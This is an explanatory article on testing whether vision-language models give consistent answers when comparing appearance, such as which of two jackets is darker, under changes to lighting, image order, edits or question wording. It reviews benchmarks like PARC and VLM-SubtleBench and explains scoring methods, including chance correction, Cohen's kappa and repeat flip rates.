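# How consistently vision-language models compare appearance when lighting, pose, image quality or wording changes

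## What it means for a visual comparison to be consistent

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images and text as input and answers in text. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all run on such models. People ask them to compare how things look, such as which of two paint samples is warmer, whether two photographs show the same handbag, or which of two jackets is darker. These answers are useful only if they stay the same when things irrelevant to the question change. If a shopper photographs the same two jackets an hour later in duller light and the model now says the other one is darker, at least one of its answers was wrong.

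Consistency is the share of cases in which a model's answer stays the same when it should and reverses when it should. It does not measure whether the answer is correct, so it is easy to misread. The example throughout is a photograph of a black jacket on the left, a photograph of a charcoal-grey jacket on the right, and the question "Which is darker?"

### From two photographs to one word

The software first cuts each photograph into a grid of square patches, often 14 or 16 pixels on a side. A vision encoder, which is a neural network trained on a very large number of pictures, turns each patch into a list of numbers that summarises the patch and some of its surroundings. A bridge module then converts these lists into visual tokens, which have the same format as the words and pieces of words that a language model takes as input. *MLLM-CompBench* (Kil, Mai and colleagues, 2024) describes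 this combination of encoder, bridge and language model as the general pattern, though the makers of closed commercial models publish little about their internals.

The language model receives the visual tokens of both jackets together with the question and computes a probability for each possible next word. "Left" might get 0.7 and "right" 0.3. The software then chooses a word using a setting called temperature. At zero it takes the more likely word, and above zero it draws one at random, with the more likely word coming up more often.

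No step in this chain is designed to measure the cloth. The language model may well do something equivalent to comparing two brightness readings, but nobody programmed it to. In many designs, the encoder processes the two photographs separately, and the language model compares them using only the encoder's summaries. It cannot recover a slight difference in shade that those summaries leave out.

### Accuracy, consistency, repeatability, sensitivity

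Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. For the jackets it requires someone to know which one really is darker.

Consistency requires only the model's own answers. A tester begins with an original pair, meaning the two unaltered images with their question, and makes an alteration. Dimming the lamp is an answer-preserving alteration: the black jacket is still the darker one. Changing the question to "Which is lighter?" is an answer-reversing alteration, because the correct answer moves from "left" to "right". The tester then checks whether the model's answer stayed or moved accordingly. (Whether it also matches the answer to a written description of the jackets, known as cross-modal consistency, is a separate matter.)

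Repeatability is how consistently a model answers when nothing is altered. The tester sends the same photographs and question many times and counts how often the answer changes, which gives the repeat flip rate. This rate can be above zero because the model's answer may be sampled at random. *VLM-SubtleBench* (Kim, Lee and Park, 2026), for instance, used a default temperature of 0.5, at which a model that gives two answers similar probabilities will sometimes output one and sometimes the other. If the answer changes on a fifth of identical repeats, then a change on a fifth of pairs after new lighting is no evidence that the lighting had an effect.

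Sensitivity is how much the model's answer depends on a real difference. To test it, one could dye the grey jacket darker in small steps until it is darker than the black one, and see whether the model's answer changes near the point where the two match. Experiments on human vision work in much this way, and *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) applied the method to models, using single images. It presented patterns of differing fineness at a range of contrast levels, ten times per condition, and asked the model whether it could detect a pattern. It then fitted a curve to how often the model answered yes.

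Four hypothetical models show how a model can do well on one of these properties and badly on another. The figures assume a large set of jacket pairs, with the darker jacket on the left in half of them.

| Imaginary model | Accuracy | Consistency under new light | Consistency when the question becomes "Which is lighter?" | Repeat flip rate | Sensitive to the difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
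| Always answers "left" | 50% | 100% | 0% | 0% | No |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | No |
| Always names the wrong jacket | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| Always names the right jacket | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | Yes |

A test that varied only the lighting would give a perfect consistency score to a model that always answers "left", even if it received no images. Asking a question that reverses the correct answer exposes this model, but only a check against the correct answers exposes a model that is always wrong. A model that answers at random changes its answer about 50% of the time under new lighting, which looks like sensitivity to lighting. The repeat flip rate shows that its answers change just as often when the same question is repeated with nothing changed.

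Real models come closer to the first row than one might hope. *When the Judge Acts* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model from the Qwen family chose the best image from a small set. It picked the first image in 44.8% of calls, compared with the 27.8% expected if its choices were spread evenly across positions, and its choice changed on 54.0% of the prompts when the images were reordered. *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias* (2026) found a similar bias towards the first of several written answer options in the LLaVA family of open models. When the right option was in the worst position, their accuracy was between a third and two thirds of what it was with that option in the best position.

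A result from Kim and colleagues corresponds to the third row. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, what had changed between two drawings of coloured shapes when one shape had shifted slightly in hue. On magenta shapes, GPT-4o scored close to 0%, well below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options, which suggests that it repeatedly made the same kind of mistake.

### "Is darker" and "looks darker here"

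The jacket made of darker cloth may not be the darker one in the photograph, a difference we have ignored in the example so far.

Suppose the black jacket reflects 5% of the light that falls on it and the charcoal jacket reflects 10%. The black jacket hangs in the sun and the charcoal one in the shade, where there is a quarter as much light. If four units of light fall on the black jacket and one on the charcoal jacket, they reflect 0.2 and 0.1 units, so at the same exposure the black jacket looks brighter in the image. The answer to "Which jacket is darker?" is still "the black one", because the question is about a surface property, what the object is physically like whatever the light. The answer to "Which looks darker here?" is "the charcoal one", because this question is about the apparent look, how the object appears in one particular image.

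A change in lighting should not change a model's answer about which surface is darker, but it can change the correct answer about which one looks darker in the image. A tester who confuses these two questions will penalize correct answers. A model that only compares pixel brightness will also seem inconsistent on the first question and flawless on the second, even though it does the same thing in both cases. The wording "Which is darker?" doesn't specify which question is meant, and in ordinary photographs people can reasonably disagree about the right answer.

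People mostly answer the question about the surface without noticing that there is another question. A sheet of white paper looks white both at noon and by candlelight, though the light reaching the eye differs greatly in strength and colour. This is an example of perceptual constancy, which means judging a surface property, size or shape as unchanged although its image has changed. Jimenez-Navarro, Serrano and Masia (2026), in *AppCon-Bench*, call people's constancy for materials "remarkable". They gave vision-language models and human observers five tasks that involved judging an object's material while its lighting or shape varied, and found both similarities and systematic differences between the two groups.

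How much constancy models show depends on the property being judged. *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports mean accuracies across 155 models of 0.723 for shape, 0.588 for colour and 0.584 for size. The study attributes the higher accuracy for shape to simple geometric shortcuts, which is plausible, although accuracy scores alone cannot establish it. Models varied widely (the standard deviation for colour was 0.185), so the mean is a poor guide to any particular model. Interpreting these scores, and every score below, also requires knowing how many options each question had, because an accuracy of 0.588 would be barely better than guessing with two options but respectable with four.

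### How well models compare unaltered pairs

Consistency is worth measuring only where a model can do the comparison. If it is guessing on the original pair, its answers to altered versions are guesses too. The best evidence of whether a model can do the comparison comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. They nearly always use forced choice, in which the model must pick from a set of options, such as "left" or "right", so that a program can mark the answers.

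MLLM-CompBench was the first large benchmark to cover many kinds of comparison, though it is now mainly of historical interest. Kil and colleagues assembled about 39,800 questions on pairs of images from fourteen existing datasets, in eight categories that range from visual attributes and emotions to counting and image quality. About 2,400 of the questions concern clothing ("Which coat is more floral?"). By default, they joined each pair side by side into a single image and asked about left and right. GPT-4V, the strongest model in the first round, averaged 74.7%, compared with 43.1% for guessing. GPT-4o later reached 83.1% overall and 97.0% on the clothing questions.

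Those clothing scores somewhat overstate how well the models do, because the annotators discarded pairs with an ambiguous difference and kept only questions on which they all agreed. This removed the close calls, where answers are probably least stable. Even so, five people who had not taken part in the labelling scored only 86.5% on a sample of 140 questions, while GPT-4V scored 68.6%. In an error relevant to the jackets, GPT-4V misjudged which of two planes was bluer when one was nearly the same blue as its background.

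Kil and colleagues also tested a two-step comparison, in which GPT-4V judged each image alone, for example by estimating how many feet away a table was, and then compared its two written answers. Its accuracy on distance questions fell from 56.1% to 36.3%. Two absolute judgements seem to be harder for models than one relative judgement, as they often are for people.

By 2025 the leading models did well on the benchmark. When Kim and colleagues reran it, GPT-5-thinking scored 86.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.2%. These scores can't be compared directly with the older ones, because the same rerun gave GPT-4o 75.7%, more than seven points below its original score.

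VLM-SubtleBench contains 13,000 questions about pairs of nearly identical pictures, whereas the pairs in MLLM-CompBench usually show different objects or scenes, such as two different lemons. Some of the VLM-SubtleBench pairs are two frames from the same video, or chest X-rays of one patient on two visits. In others, an image editor has recoloured a single object, or a program has drawn simple shapes and made one of them 5 to 10% lighter or darker. People scored 95.5% on a sample of 1,000 questions. GPT-5-thinking scored highest among the models with 77.8%, followed by o3 with 75.7% and GPT-5-main with 71.3%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68.2% and GPT-4o 61.6%. Guessing would score 43.3%.

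The models differed widely on the questions most like the jacket comparison, which the averages don't show. On the drawn shapes with a small change in brightness or size, GPT-5-thinking scored 84.4%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 33.4% and GPT-4o 31.3%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Kim and colleagues tested how large a difference GPT-4o needed by varying the brightness step, with 100 pairs at each setting. Its accuracy was roughly at the level of guessing with a 5% step and rose above 70% only with a step of about 25%. This is sensitivity in the sense given above, and any test of consistency has to use differences large enough for the model to detect. If the shades of two jackets differed by 5%, GPT-4o's answers would probably vary whether or not the lighting changed.

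How the pair is presented also matters, though less. When Kim and colleagues joined the two images into one, as MLLM-CompBench does, GPT-5-main's average dropped from 71.3% to 68.2%. Letting the model write out some reasoning before answering raised the average to 73.1%.

Two 2026 benchmarks that include newer models report very different scores. In *DiCoBench* (Li and Peng, 2026), the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 58.1%, GPT-5 scored 42.6% and people scored 98.3%. In *VDiff-Bench* (Wan, Zheng and Chang, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89.6% and GPT-5.4 scored 84.4%. Much of the gap is probably due to the searching that *DiCoBench* requires. Its images are nearly 2,000 pixels across, each edited region covers less than 5% of the picture and there is no hint where to look, so the task is much harder than comparing two jackets that fill their frames. People needed time to search too, and their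 lead over Gemini 3 Pro shrank under a short time limit.

The *VDiff-Bench* results by category bear more directly on light and colour. For slight shifts in the colour of a whole image, by at most 12 steps on a scale of 256, GPT-5.4 scored 83.7% and the open model Kimi K2.5 scored 93.9%. For changes in illumination, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored highest, at 90.8%, and Grok 4.3 scored 55.9%. The models had to detect the change of light, whereas a test of constancy would require them to disregard it. A high score therefore shows that the information reaches the language model, but not how the model uses it when asked about the cloth.

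The small open models in the same study resemble the model that always answers "left", because they often gave the same wrong answer. Every question offered "no difference" as an option, and it was always wrong. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) chose it on 51.3 to 80.9% of the questions about whole-image colour, noise, texture and illumination. LLaVA-OneVision, one of the three, scored 1.4% on whole-image colour. Such a model would appear consistent in a test that asked only whether two jackets were still the same colour under a new lamp. *VDiff-Bench* cannot show whether models have the opposite fault, inventing a difference between identical images, because every pair in it contains a real difference.

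As of October 2026, the newest closed models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4) seem to have no public scores on pair comparison. The results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 are the nearest guide, though the newer models may well do better.

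## Altering the images and the question: how a test is built

To test consistency, a tester takes a comparison that the model can already make, changes one thing about it, and checks whether the answer stays the same or reverses as it should. Most of the work is making sure that each change has the effect the tester expects.

### The procedure, with two jackets

Take the black jacket on the left, the charcoal jacket on the right and the question "Which is darker?"

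1. Choose original pairs of known difficulty. One pair is not enough. The tester needs some easy pairs (black and cream) and some closer ones (black and charcoal), with the darker jacket on the left in half of them. Pairs that the model cannot tell apart are no use.
2. Define each alteration and its strength. "Dimmer light" is too vague. "The same lamp at half power, with the camera's exposure locked" is a definition, and the lock matters because a camera on automatic would cancel most of the dimming. Two or three strengths show whether the answers change gradually or all at once.
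3. State the expected answer before running anything. This depends on whether the question is about the cloth or about the photograph. Suppose the tester shines more light on the black jacket only. Its cloth reflects half as much of the light as the charcoal, so it still looks darker until it receives twice as much light. Beyond that point the alteration still preserves the answer about the cloth, but it reverses the answer about which jacket looks darker.
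4. Check the alteration. The tester can measure the pixel values on each jacket, and can ask a few people who have not seen the original pair the same question about the altered one.
5. Include identical repeats. Sending the unaltered pair ten times or more gives the repeat flip rate.
6. Run every version in a new conversation, so that the model's earlier answer is not part of its input. Record the full reply, the model version and the settings.

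For this pair, the expected answers are:

| What the tester sends | Kind of alteration | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| The original pair again | None (identical repeat) | Left |
| Both jackets under the lamp at half power | Answer-preserving | Left |
| "Of these two jackets, which one is darker?" | Answer-preserving | Left |
| The two photographs in the opposite order (order swap) | Answer-reversing | Right |
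| "Which is lighter?" | Answer-reversing | Right |
| A cream jacket in place of the black one | Answer-reversing | Right |
| Order swap and "Which is lighter?" together | Two reversals, which cancel | Left |

The table gives answers by side. A tester who records them by jacket has to fill in the order-swap row differently, because the black jacket is darker on either side. Mixing the two conventions would reverse the score on every swap.

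Identical repeats can also make a model look steadier than it is, because at a temperature of zero its answers may stay the same across repeats but still change when the picture is trivially altered. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) turned off random sampling and shifted pictures sideways by up to 16 pixels, wrapping the lost strip round to the other edge. GPT-4o changed its answer on 8% of the shifted pictures, and for 19% of the original pictures, at least one shift changed the answer. Closed models can vary slightly even at temperature zero, so some of these changes may be ordinary repeat noise. The questions were about single pictures, but a sham alteration such as a shift of a few pixels would be a useful second baseline for the jackets too.

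### Why one kind of alteration is not enough

Alterations that keep the correct answer the same cannot expose a model that makes the same mistake every time. *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) measured how much this matters for questions about charts. Charts suit this test because a program draws them from data. The program can redraw the same data in another style, which should not change the answer, or it can change the data, which should change the answer by a known amount.

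The open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 900 questions. In 97 cases its answer was wrong but stayed largely the same across the restyled charts, so a test of restyling alone would have missed these errors. Changing the data exposed 54% of them but also flagged 14% of correct answers.

An edit can expose some errors but not others. Suppose a model always reads a bar as 10 units too high, so it reports 30 for a bar of 20. If the tester adds 5 to the data, the bar becomes 25 and the model reports 35. Its answer has risen by 5, as it should, so the test misses the error. If the tester doubles the data instead, the bar becomes 40 and the model reports 50, which isn't double its first answer of 30, so the test exposes the error. In general, an edit can't expose an error when the two commute, meaning that applying them in either order gives the same result.

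Swaps can be weak for the same reason. A model that always confuses label A with label B will pass a test that swaps A and B, because its wrong answers swap as required. Swapping two labels exposed 2 of the 31 steady errors that Khanbayov and Kurban tried it on, while multiplying the data exposed 57 of 64. On another model, InternVL2-8B, the swap exposed 52.5%, probably because that model made more mistakes about which label belonged where. How well an alteration exposes errors therefore depends on which errors the model tends to make.

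A model that always names the wrong jacket passes both the order swap and the switch to "Which is lighter?", because its wrong answers reverse each time. With only two possible answers, no reversal can expose these errors, so the tester needs to know which jacket really is darker. In tests with more options, the tester can instead move every label along by one place. On 150 charts with six categories, this exposed 66 errors, compared with 8 for swapping two labels. By the same calculation, shifting the labels has no advantage with four categories or fewer.

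### A worked case: eleven alterations, 22 models

In *PARC*, Schmalfuss, Chang and colleagues (2025) applied both kinds of alteration to the question and to the images. The 22 open models they tested date from 2023 and 2024, so the results are out of date, but the design is still a good template for this kind of test.

Six of the seven datasets consist of image pairs that Kil and colleagues assembled for MLLM-CompBench. Four cover the attributes and states of everyday objects, one covers distance from the camera in indoor scenes, and one covers clothing. For each pair, the model answers "left" or "right". The seventh dataset, MMBench, contains multiple-choice questions about single images.

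A language model, LLaMA3-70B, rewrote the questions in six ways. Of the five image alterations, blur, brightening and rotation by 90° preserve the answer, while the order swap and the exchange reverse it. The exchange replaces the correct image with a new one, chosen so that the other image becomes the correct answer. For example, if the question is which animal has longer fur and the correct answer is an alpaca rather than an otter, the exchange replaces the alpaca with an animal whose fur is shorter than the otter's.

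Exchanging the images took manual work. For each question, such as which cloud is whiter, Schmalfuss and colleagues gathered the images that had lost a comparison, marked which would win against which others, and picked replacements from these. Dropping every pair without a suitable replacement left 846 of about 6,500 pairs, with as few as 56 in one dataset and 385 in the largest.

The table gives consistency averaged over the 22 models and the six two-image datasets, with each dataset counting equally. The scores are chance-corrected, so 0 means no more consistent than random answers and 1 means perfect consistency (the next section gives the formula). With two options, raw agreement equals (1 + score) / 2, so a score of 0 corresponds to 50% agreement.

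| Alteration | Example or description | Correct answer | Chance-corrected consistency | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | Both images less sharp | Stays | 0.78 | 89% |
| Instruction | "State which animal has longer fur." | Stays | 0.76 | 88% |
| Fewer words | "Which fur is longer?" | Stays | 0.71 | 86% |
| Rotation | Images turned by 90° | Stays | 0.66 | 83% |
| More words | "In the presented picture, which animal has longer fur?" | Stays | 0.61 | 80% |
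| Brightening | Images made lighter | Stays | 0.60 | 80% |
| Order swap | Left and right images trade places | Reverses | 0.46 | 73% |
| "Not" | "Which animal has not longer fur?" | Reverses | 0.40 | 70% |
| "Less" | "Which animal has less long fur?" | Reverses | 0.24 | 62% |
| Opposite word | "Which animal has shorter fur?" | Reverses | 0.14 | 57% |
| Exchange | A losing image replaces the correct one | Reverses | 0.00 | 50% |

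The models scored higher on every alteration that preserved the answer than on any that reversed it, as one would expect if they tend to repeat an answer whatever the question requires. This was clearest for distance. When the question changed from which object was closer to which was farther, the models named the same side about two thirds of the time, which is worse than chance.

The models were not guessing after the exchange, although their raw agreement of 50% could suggest it. Their average accuracy was about 66%, down from 74% on the original pairs. Together, the accuracy and consistency figures imply that the models were right both before and after the exchange on roughly 45% of pairs, compared with about 62% for the order swap.

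A possible explanation is that the order swap doesn't require a comparison. A model that associates alpacas with long fur will pick the alpaca whichever side it is on. Without the alpaca, the model has to compare two animals with shortish fur, and one that has learned "otters are not the furry ones" will wrongly reject the otter again. But the new pairs may also be harder, since both images lost earlier comparisons, and any mistakes in the manual labelling would lower the scores too. These results don't distinguish between the explanations.

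For clothing, the nearest match to the jackets, the scores were 0.83 for blur, 0.61 for brightening, 0.56 for rotation and 0.45 for the order swap. The opposite word and the exchange both scored about 0. There were only 114 clothing pairs, so small differences between these scores mean little.

The published overall averages are less suitable for comparing alterations, because they include MMBench only where it has a score. Each MMBench question has only one image, so the order swap and the exchange can't be applied to it, and MMBench has no "less" version. Including MMBench raises the average for brightening from 0.60 to 0.63 and lowers the average for the opposite word from 0.14 to 0.09, but doesn't change the averages for the order swap and the exchange. The conversion to raw agreement also doesn't work for MMBench, because its questions have 3.7 options on average.

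### Differences between model families

The models differed as much as the alterations did. These scores average all eleven alterations over the same six datasets.

| Family | Models tested | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2 | 6 | 0.27 | 0.71 |
| Cambrian | 4 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 4 | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| CogVLM | 3 | −0.05 | 0.57 |
| CogVLM2 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 2 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
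| Qwen-VL | 2 | 0.10 | 0.35 |

Larger models usually did better than smaller ones in the same family. InternVL2 scored 0.27 with 1 billion parameters and 0.71 with 40 billion, and the higher score corresponds to raw agreement of about 85%. Size does not explain the differences between families, though, and Schmalfuss and colleagues suggest that well-chosen training data does. They say that Cambrian, trained on about 10 million carefully selected examples, was more reliable than models trained on more than a billion items collected from the web. The evidence for this is thin, because CogVLM Chat, one of the web-trained models, scored 0.57, about the same as the 13-billion-parameter Cambrian model at 0.56.

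The lowest score in the table, from a CogVLM model built for locating objects in images, is largely an artefact of how the testers read the replies. The model often wrote text that matched neither option. The supplement to *PARC* reports that the model's consistency on the six datasets rises from −0.05 to about 0.40 when the tester ignores the text and takes whichever option the model gave the higher probability. This rescoring needs the probabilities, so it cannot be done from saved labels of "left", "right" or "invalid" alone.

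The supplement also covers a few combined alterations. Brightening the images and adding "not" to the question gave a consistency of 0.26, compared with 0.35 for "not" alone and 0.63 for brightening alone (these figures include MMBench). Most combinations did about as badly as the worse of their two parts, or worse. Testing alterations one at a time therefore seems a reasonable way to limit the number of tests, although it will make a model look somewhat better than it would be on a photograph that is both badly lit and badly described.

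### How alterations go wrong

Brightening an image can erase the difference the question is about. Image files usually store brightness on a scale from 0 to 255. Suppose two pale shirts have values of 200 and 230. Brightening by 30% would take them to 260 and 299, but both are capped at 255, so the shirts look identical. This is called clipping. If a model's answer then changes, that is not an error. The black and charcoal jackets, at perhaps 20 and 40, would still differ after the same brightening, but subtracting 40 from every value would turn both to 0.

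Rotation can make the answer options meaningless. If the tester joins two photographs side by side and then turns the result 90° clockwise, the left jacket ends up at the top and the right one at the bottom, so neither "left" nor "right" is a usable answer. The tester can avoid this by rotating each photograph before joining them. Some questions also depend on direction within a single picture. Rosenfeld and colleagues used a language model to separate questions whose answers can change with rotation, such as which way a sculpture of a turtle faces, from questions whose answers can't, such as whether a man is wearing a grey suit. Answers to the first kind changed much more often, as they should. Only changes in answers to the second kind are failures, and there were a fair number of those.

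Rewording a question can change how hard it is. "Which animal has not longer fur?" is odd English, so the grammar may cause some of the errors. Adding "not" to a question with four options also turns one correct answer into three. Schmalfuss and colleagues accept any of the three, which makes the question easier to guess, and then correct for chance. A forced choice between two options avoids this problem because the negated question still has only one correct answer.

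An alteration can also make the comparison easier or harder. Replacing the black jacket with a cream one reverses the answer, but it also makes a close comparison obvious. Khanbayov and Kurban checked for this by comparing accuracy before and after each edit. Three of their five edits changed accuracy by no more than 2.3 percentage points. Removing the tallest bar raised it by 7 to 12.5 points, and adding a constant raised it by 4 to 8. They had designed the edits to avoid making questions harder and hadn't intended to make any easier, so changes in difficulty are worth measuring even when the design looks sound.

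Generative editing, in which a model redraws a picture according to a written instruction such as "make the lamp dimmer", carries the greatest risk because the model may also change other things. In an example from *Rethinking Where to Edit* (2026), the editor Qwen-Image-Edit changed a woman's appearance although the instruction had nothing to do with her. The problem is common enough that *DLEBench* (2026), a test of edits to small objects, uses the label "Over Modification" for edits that carry out the instruction but lose details of the object that should have stayed. *VIBE* (2026) reports that editors also differ considerably in how well they preserve identity, lighting and fine detail.

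Even a slight change to the weave or shade of the jackets' cloth would spoil the test, because the expected answer assumes that the cloth is the same. *UnicEdit-10M* (2025) includes a checklist that would help here. It covers unintended changes inside the edited object, such as a new shape when the instruction was only to change the colour, and changes anywhere else in the picture, including textures, shadows and background lighting. A tester would do well to check every edited pair against it by eye and discard doubtful ones.

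### Rendered, edited and rephotographed images

There are three ways to produce an altered image, and none of them offers both full control and full realism.

Rendering gives the most control. A graphics program draws the two jackets from three-dimensional models, and the tester can halve the lamp's output while every fold and button stays in place. The program also stores the reflectance of each cloth, so the tester knows the right answer about the surface exactly. Making thousands of pairs takes little more work than making ten. But rendered scenes still do not look quite like photographs, and a model trained mainly on photographs may react to the difference. If it fails on rendered jackets, the tester cannot be sure that it would fail on real ones.

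Starting from a real photograph helps with realism, but the result depends on the editing tool. A simple filter, such as blur or brightening, makes the same change every time and leaves shapes intact. However, filters imitate new lighting poorly, because moving a real lamp also moves the shadows and highlights, while a filter only changes the existing pixel values. A generative editor can redraw the shadows convincingly but may also change the jacket. Schmalfuss and colleagues used filters and swapped real photographs. They explain that making photo-realistic changes that reverse the answer would have taken nearly as much work as building a new dataset.

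Rephotographing the jackets is the most realistic method and the slowest. The cloth is certain to be the same because the jacket is the same, but the tester loses control over everything else. A sleeve can shift between shots, daylight can come in through the window, and a phone can adjust colour and contrast automatically. A tripod, a dark room and locked camera settings prevent most of these changes, but the method is probably still too slow for producing ten thousand pairs.

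A sensible compromise is to render a large set of pairs with the light level changing in small steps, and to photograph perhaps fifty real pairs at a few of the same levels. If the model's answers start to change at about the same light level in both sets, the rendered results probably apply to photographs. Otherwise, the photographs better indicate the results a shopper would get with a phone.

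## Scoring agreement: chance, noise and accuracy

The tester has two lists of the model's answers, one for the original pairs and one for the altered pairs. Counting the answers that meet the test's requirement is easy, but interpreting the count is harder because a model that guesses, a model that favours one side and a model that is usually right can all produce similar counts.

### Raw consistency and the correction for guessing

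Raw consistency is the share of pairs on which the answer stays the same or reverses as it should. If the tester blurs 100 pairs of jacket photographs and the model repeats its answer on 89 of them, raw consistency is 0.89.

Two lists of coin tosses would score about 0.5, so Schmalfuss and colleagues rescale the result in *PARC*:

corrected score = (s − r) / (1 − r)

Here s is the raw score and r is the score that random answers would get. For the jackets this gives (0.89 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.78, so the model is 78% of the way from guessing to perfect consistency. If s is below r, the divisor is r instead, so the worst possible score is −1. Agreement on 30 of the 100 pairs would give (0.3 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −0.4.

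The same formula can correct accuracy for chance, which matters most when questions have different numbers of options. An accuracy of 0.60 becomes 0.20 with two options, but 0.45 on MMBench, where guessing is right only 27% of the time. Before the correction, models seemed better at MMBench questions containing "not" than at the originals, because a negated question has more right answers. After the correction, they did worse on the negated questions than on the originals, as they also did when questions had two options.

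### Accuracy and certainty in one number

*PARC* also has a reliability score, which combines accuracy with how sure the model is:

reliability = (2 × accuracy − 1) × certainty

Schmalfuss and colleagues measure certainty by using the model's answer probabilities to shortlist the likely answers to each question. They set the cut-off by conformal prediction, which uses questions with known answers to calibrate it so that the shortlist contains the right answer about 90% of the time. Certainty is 1 if the shortlist has one answer and 0 if it has all of them. With two options, certainty can only be 0 or 1, so average certainty is the share of questions with one shortlisted answer.

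For a model with an accuracy of 0.8 and a certainty of 0.6, correcting for chance lowers the accuracy to 0.6, so its reliability is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. A model that is always sure scores 1 if it is always right and −1 if it is always wrong. If guessing would not be right half the time, the formula first raises accuracy to a power that makes a guessing model score 0. When the score is positive, certainty and chance-corrected accuracy are each at least that high.

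However, similar reliability scores can come from different levels of accuracy and certainty. On the original questions about attributes of objects, the 22 models were right roughly three quarters of the time, with a certainty of 0.26 and a reliability score of 0.12. On questions about distance, they were right about two thirds of the time, with a certainty of 0.41 and a reliability score of 0.13. The guarantee also doesn't always hold for averages. On one dataset, the CogVLM model built for locating objects has an average reliability of −0.26, which should mean a corrected accuracy of −0.26 or lower, but its average corrected accuracy is −0.16.

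Reliability depends on the right answers, so it complements consistency but can't replace it. It also requires the model's probabilities, which the makers of closed models often don't provide.

### What Cohen's kappa adds

The correction for guessing assumes that a model without any information answers "left" half the time. Suppose a model answers "left" on 90 of 100 pairs before the lighting changes and on 90 after, and gives the same answer both times on 84. Two unrelated lists that are each 90% "left" would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of pairs, yet the corrected score is a respectable 0.68.

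Cohen's kappa, a measure first devised for comparing human raters, takes this into account:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For this model, kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.11. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) interprets kappa, when the two lists have the same mix of answers, as the share of answers that the second list would have to copy from the first, with the rest drawn at random from that mix. So the model behaves as if it copied 11% of its answers and drew the rest at random, with a nine in ten chance of "left". For a model that always says "left", expected agreement is 1 and kappa is undefined, which is reasonable because its answers carry no information about the jackets.

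In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) define error consistency as kappa applied to whether each answer is right, regardless of which option it names. With accuracies a1 and a2, the expected agreement is a1 × a2 + (1 − a1) × (1 − a2).

Kappa computed on the answers themselves ("left" or "right") can differ widely from kappa computed on whether each answer is correct. Suppose a model compares a balanced set of jacket pairs and is correct on 90% of them both before and after the alteration, but its mistakes after are independent of its mistakes before. Its answers agree on 82% of pairs. The first kappa is 0.64, because both sets of answers follow the real difference, while the second is 0, because the mistakes are unrelated. However, a model that always says "left" is correct on the same half of the pairs each time, so it gets a perfect 1 on the second version. The tester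 therefore needs the first version to detect a preference for one side.

Error consistency is hard to interpret when accuracy is very high. If a model is right on every original pair, its kappa is 0 whether it is then right on 60% or 99% of the altered pairs. When the two accuracies differ, kappa can't reach 1. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend a reference observer who is right about half the time. That would mean testing consistency on pairs the model can barely tell apart, which seems a poor choice. It is probably better to report kappa with both accuracies and the raw agreement.

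Kappa can also measure how closely a model's answers agree with people's. When Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues asked whether two objects were made of the same material, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 answered 68.1% of the questions correctly, while people answered 63.3% correctly. Its kappa with people was 0.159, slightly lower than the 0.205 for Qwen3-VL 8B, a smaller and less accurate model.

### How many answers would have changed anyway

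Suppose a model gives its more frequent answer to a question with probability p. Two independent runs agree if both give that answer, which has probability p², or if both give the other one, which has probability (1 − p)². Agreement from noise alone is therefore

p² + (1 − p)²

At p = 0.9, the repeat agreement rate is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, so the repeat flip rate, 2p(1 − p), is 18%. The flip rate rises quickly as p falls toward 0.5, from 2% at p = 0.99 to 32% at p = 0.8. For a set of pairs, the tester has to average the flip rates of the individual pairs, not calculate one rate from the average p. If p is 1 on half the pairs and 0.8 on the other half, the average p is 0.9, but the flip rate is 16%, not 18%.

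The effect of an alteration is the flip rate beyond the repeat flip rate. If 25% of answers change under a new lamp and 18% change on identical repeats, the lamp accounts for 7 points. (For an answer-reversing alteration, the flips to count are answers that failed to reverse.)

This subtraction also has to account for noise in the answers to the altered pair. If the model answers "left" with probability 0.9 on the original pair and 0.7 under the new lamp, the two answers differ in 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 34% of cases. That is 16 points above the original pair's repeat flip rate of 18%. But the altered pair's repeat flip rate is 42%, and subtracting the average of the two rates, 30%, leaves only 4 points. This remainder always equals the square of the change in probability, here (0.9 − 0.7)². The other 12 of the 16 points arise because the new lamp made the answers noisier.

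Both effects are bad for a shopper, but they are different faults. Squaring also makes small shifts very hard to see, since a change in probability of 0.1 adds only 1 point. Running each version at least ten times and comparing the shares of "left" directly is better.

All of these rates depend on temperature. A language model computes a score for each possible next word. If the score for "left" exceeds the score for "right" by d, then at temperature T the model outputs "left" with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T)), ignoring all other words. A difference of 2.2 gives a probability of 0.90 at a temperature of 1 and 0.99 at 0.5. The repeat flip rate falls from 18% to 2.4%, and reaches zero at a temperature of zero, even though the scores are the same. Flip rates measured at different temperatures are therefore not comparable.

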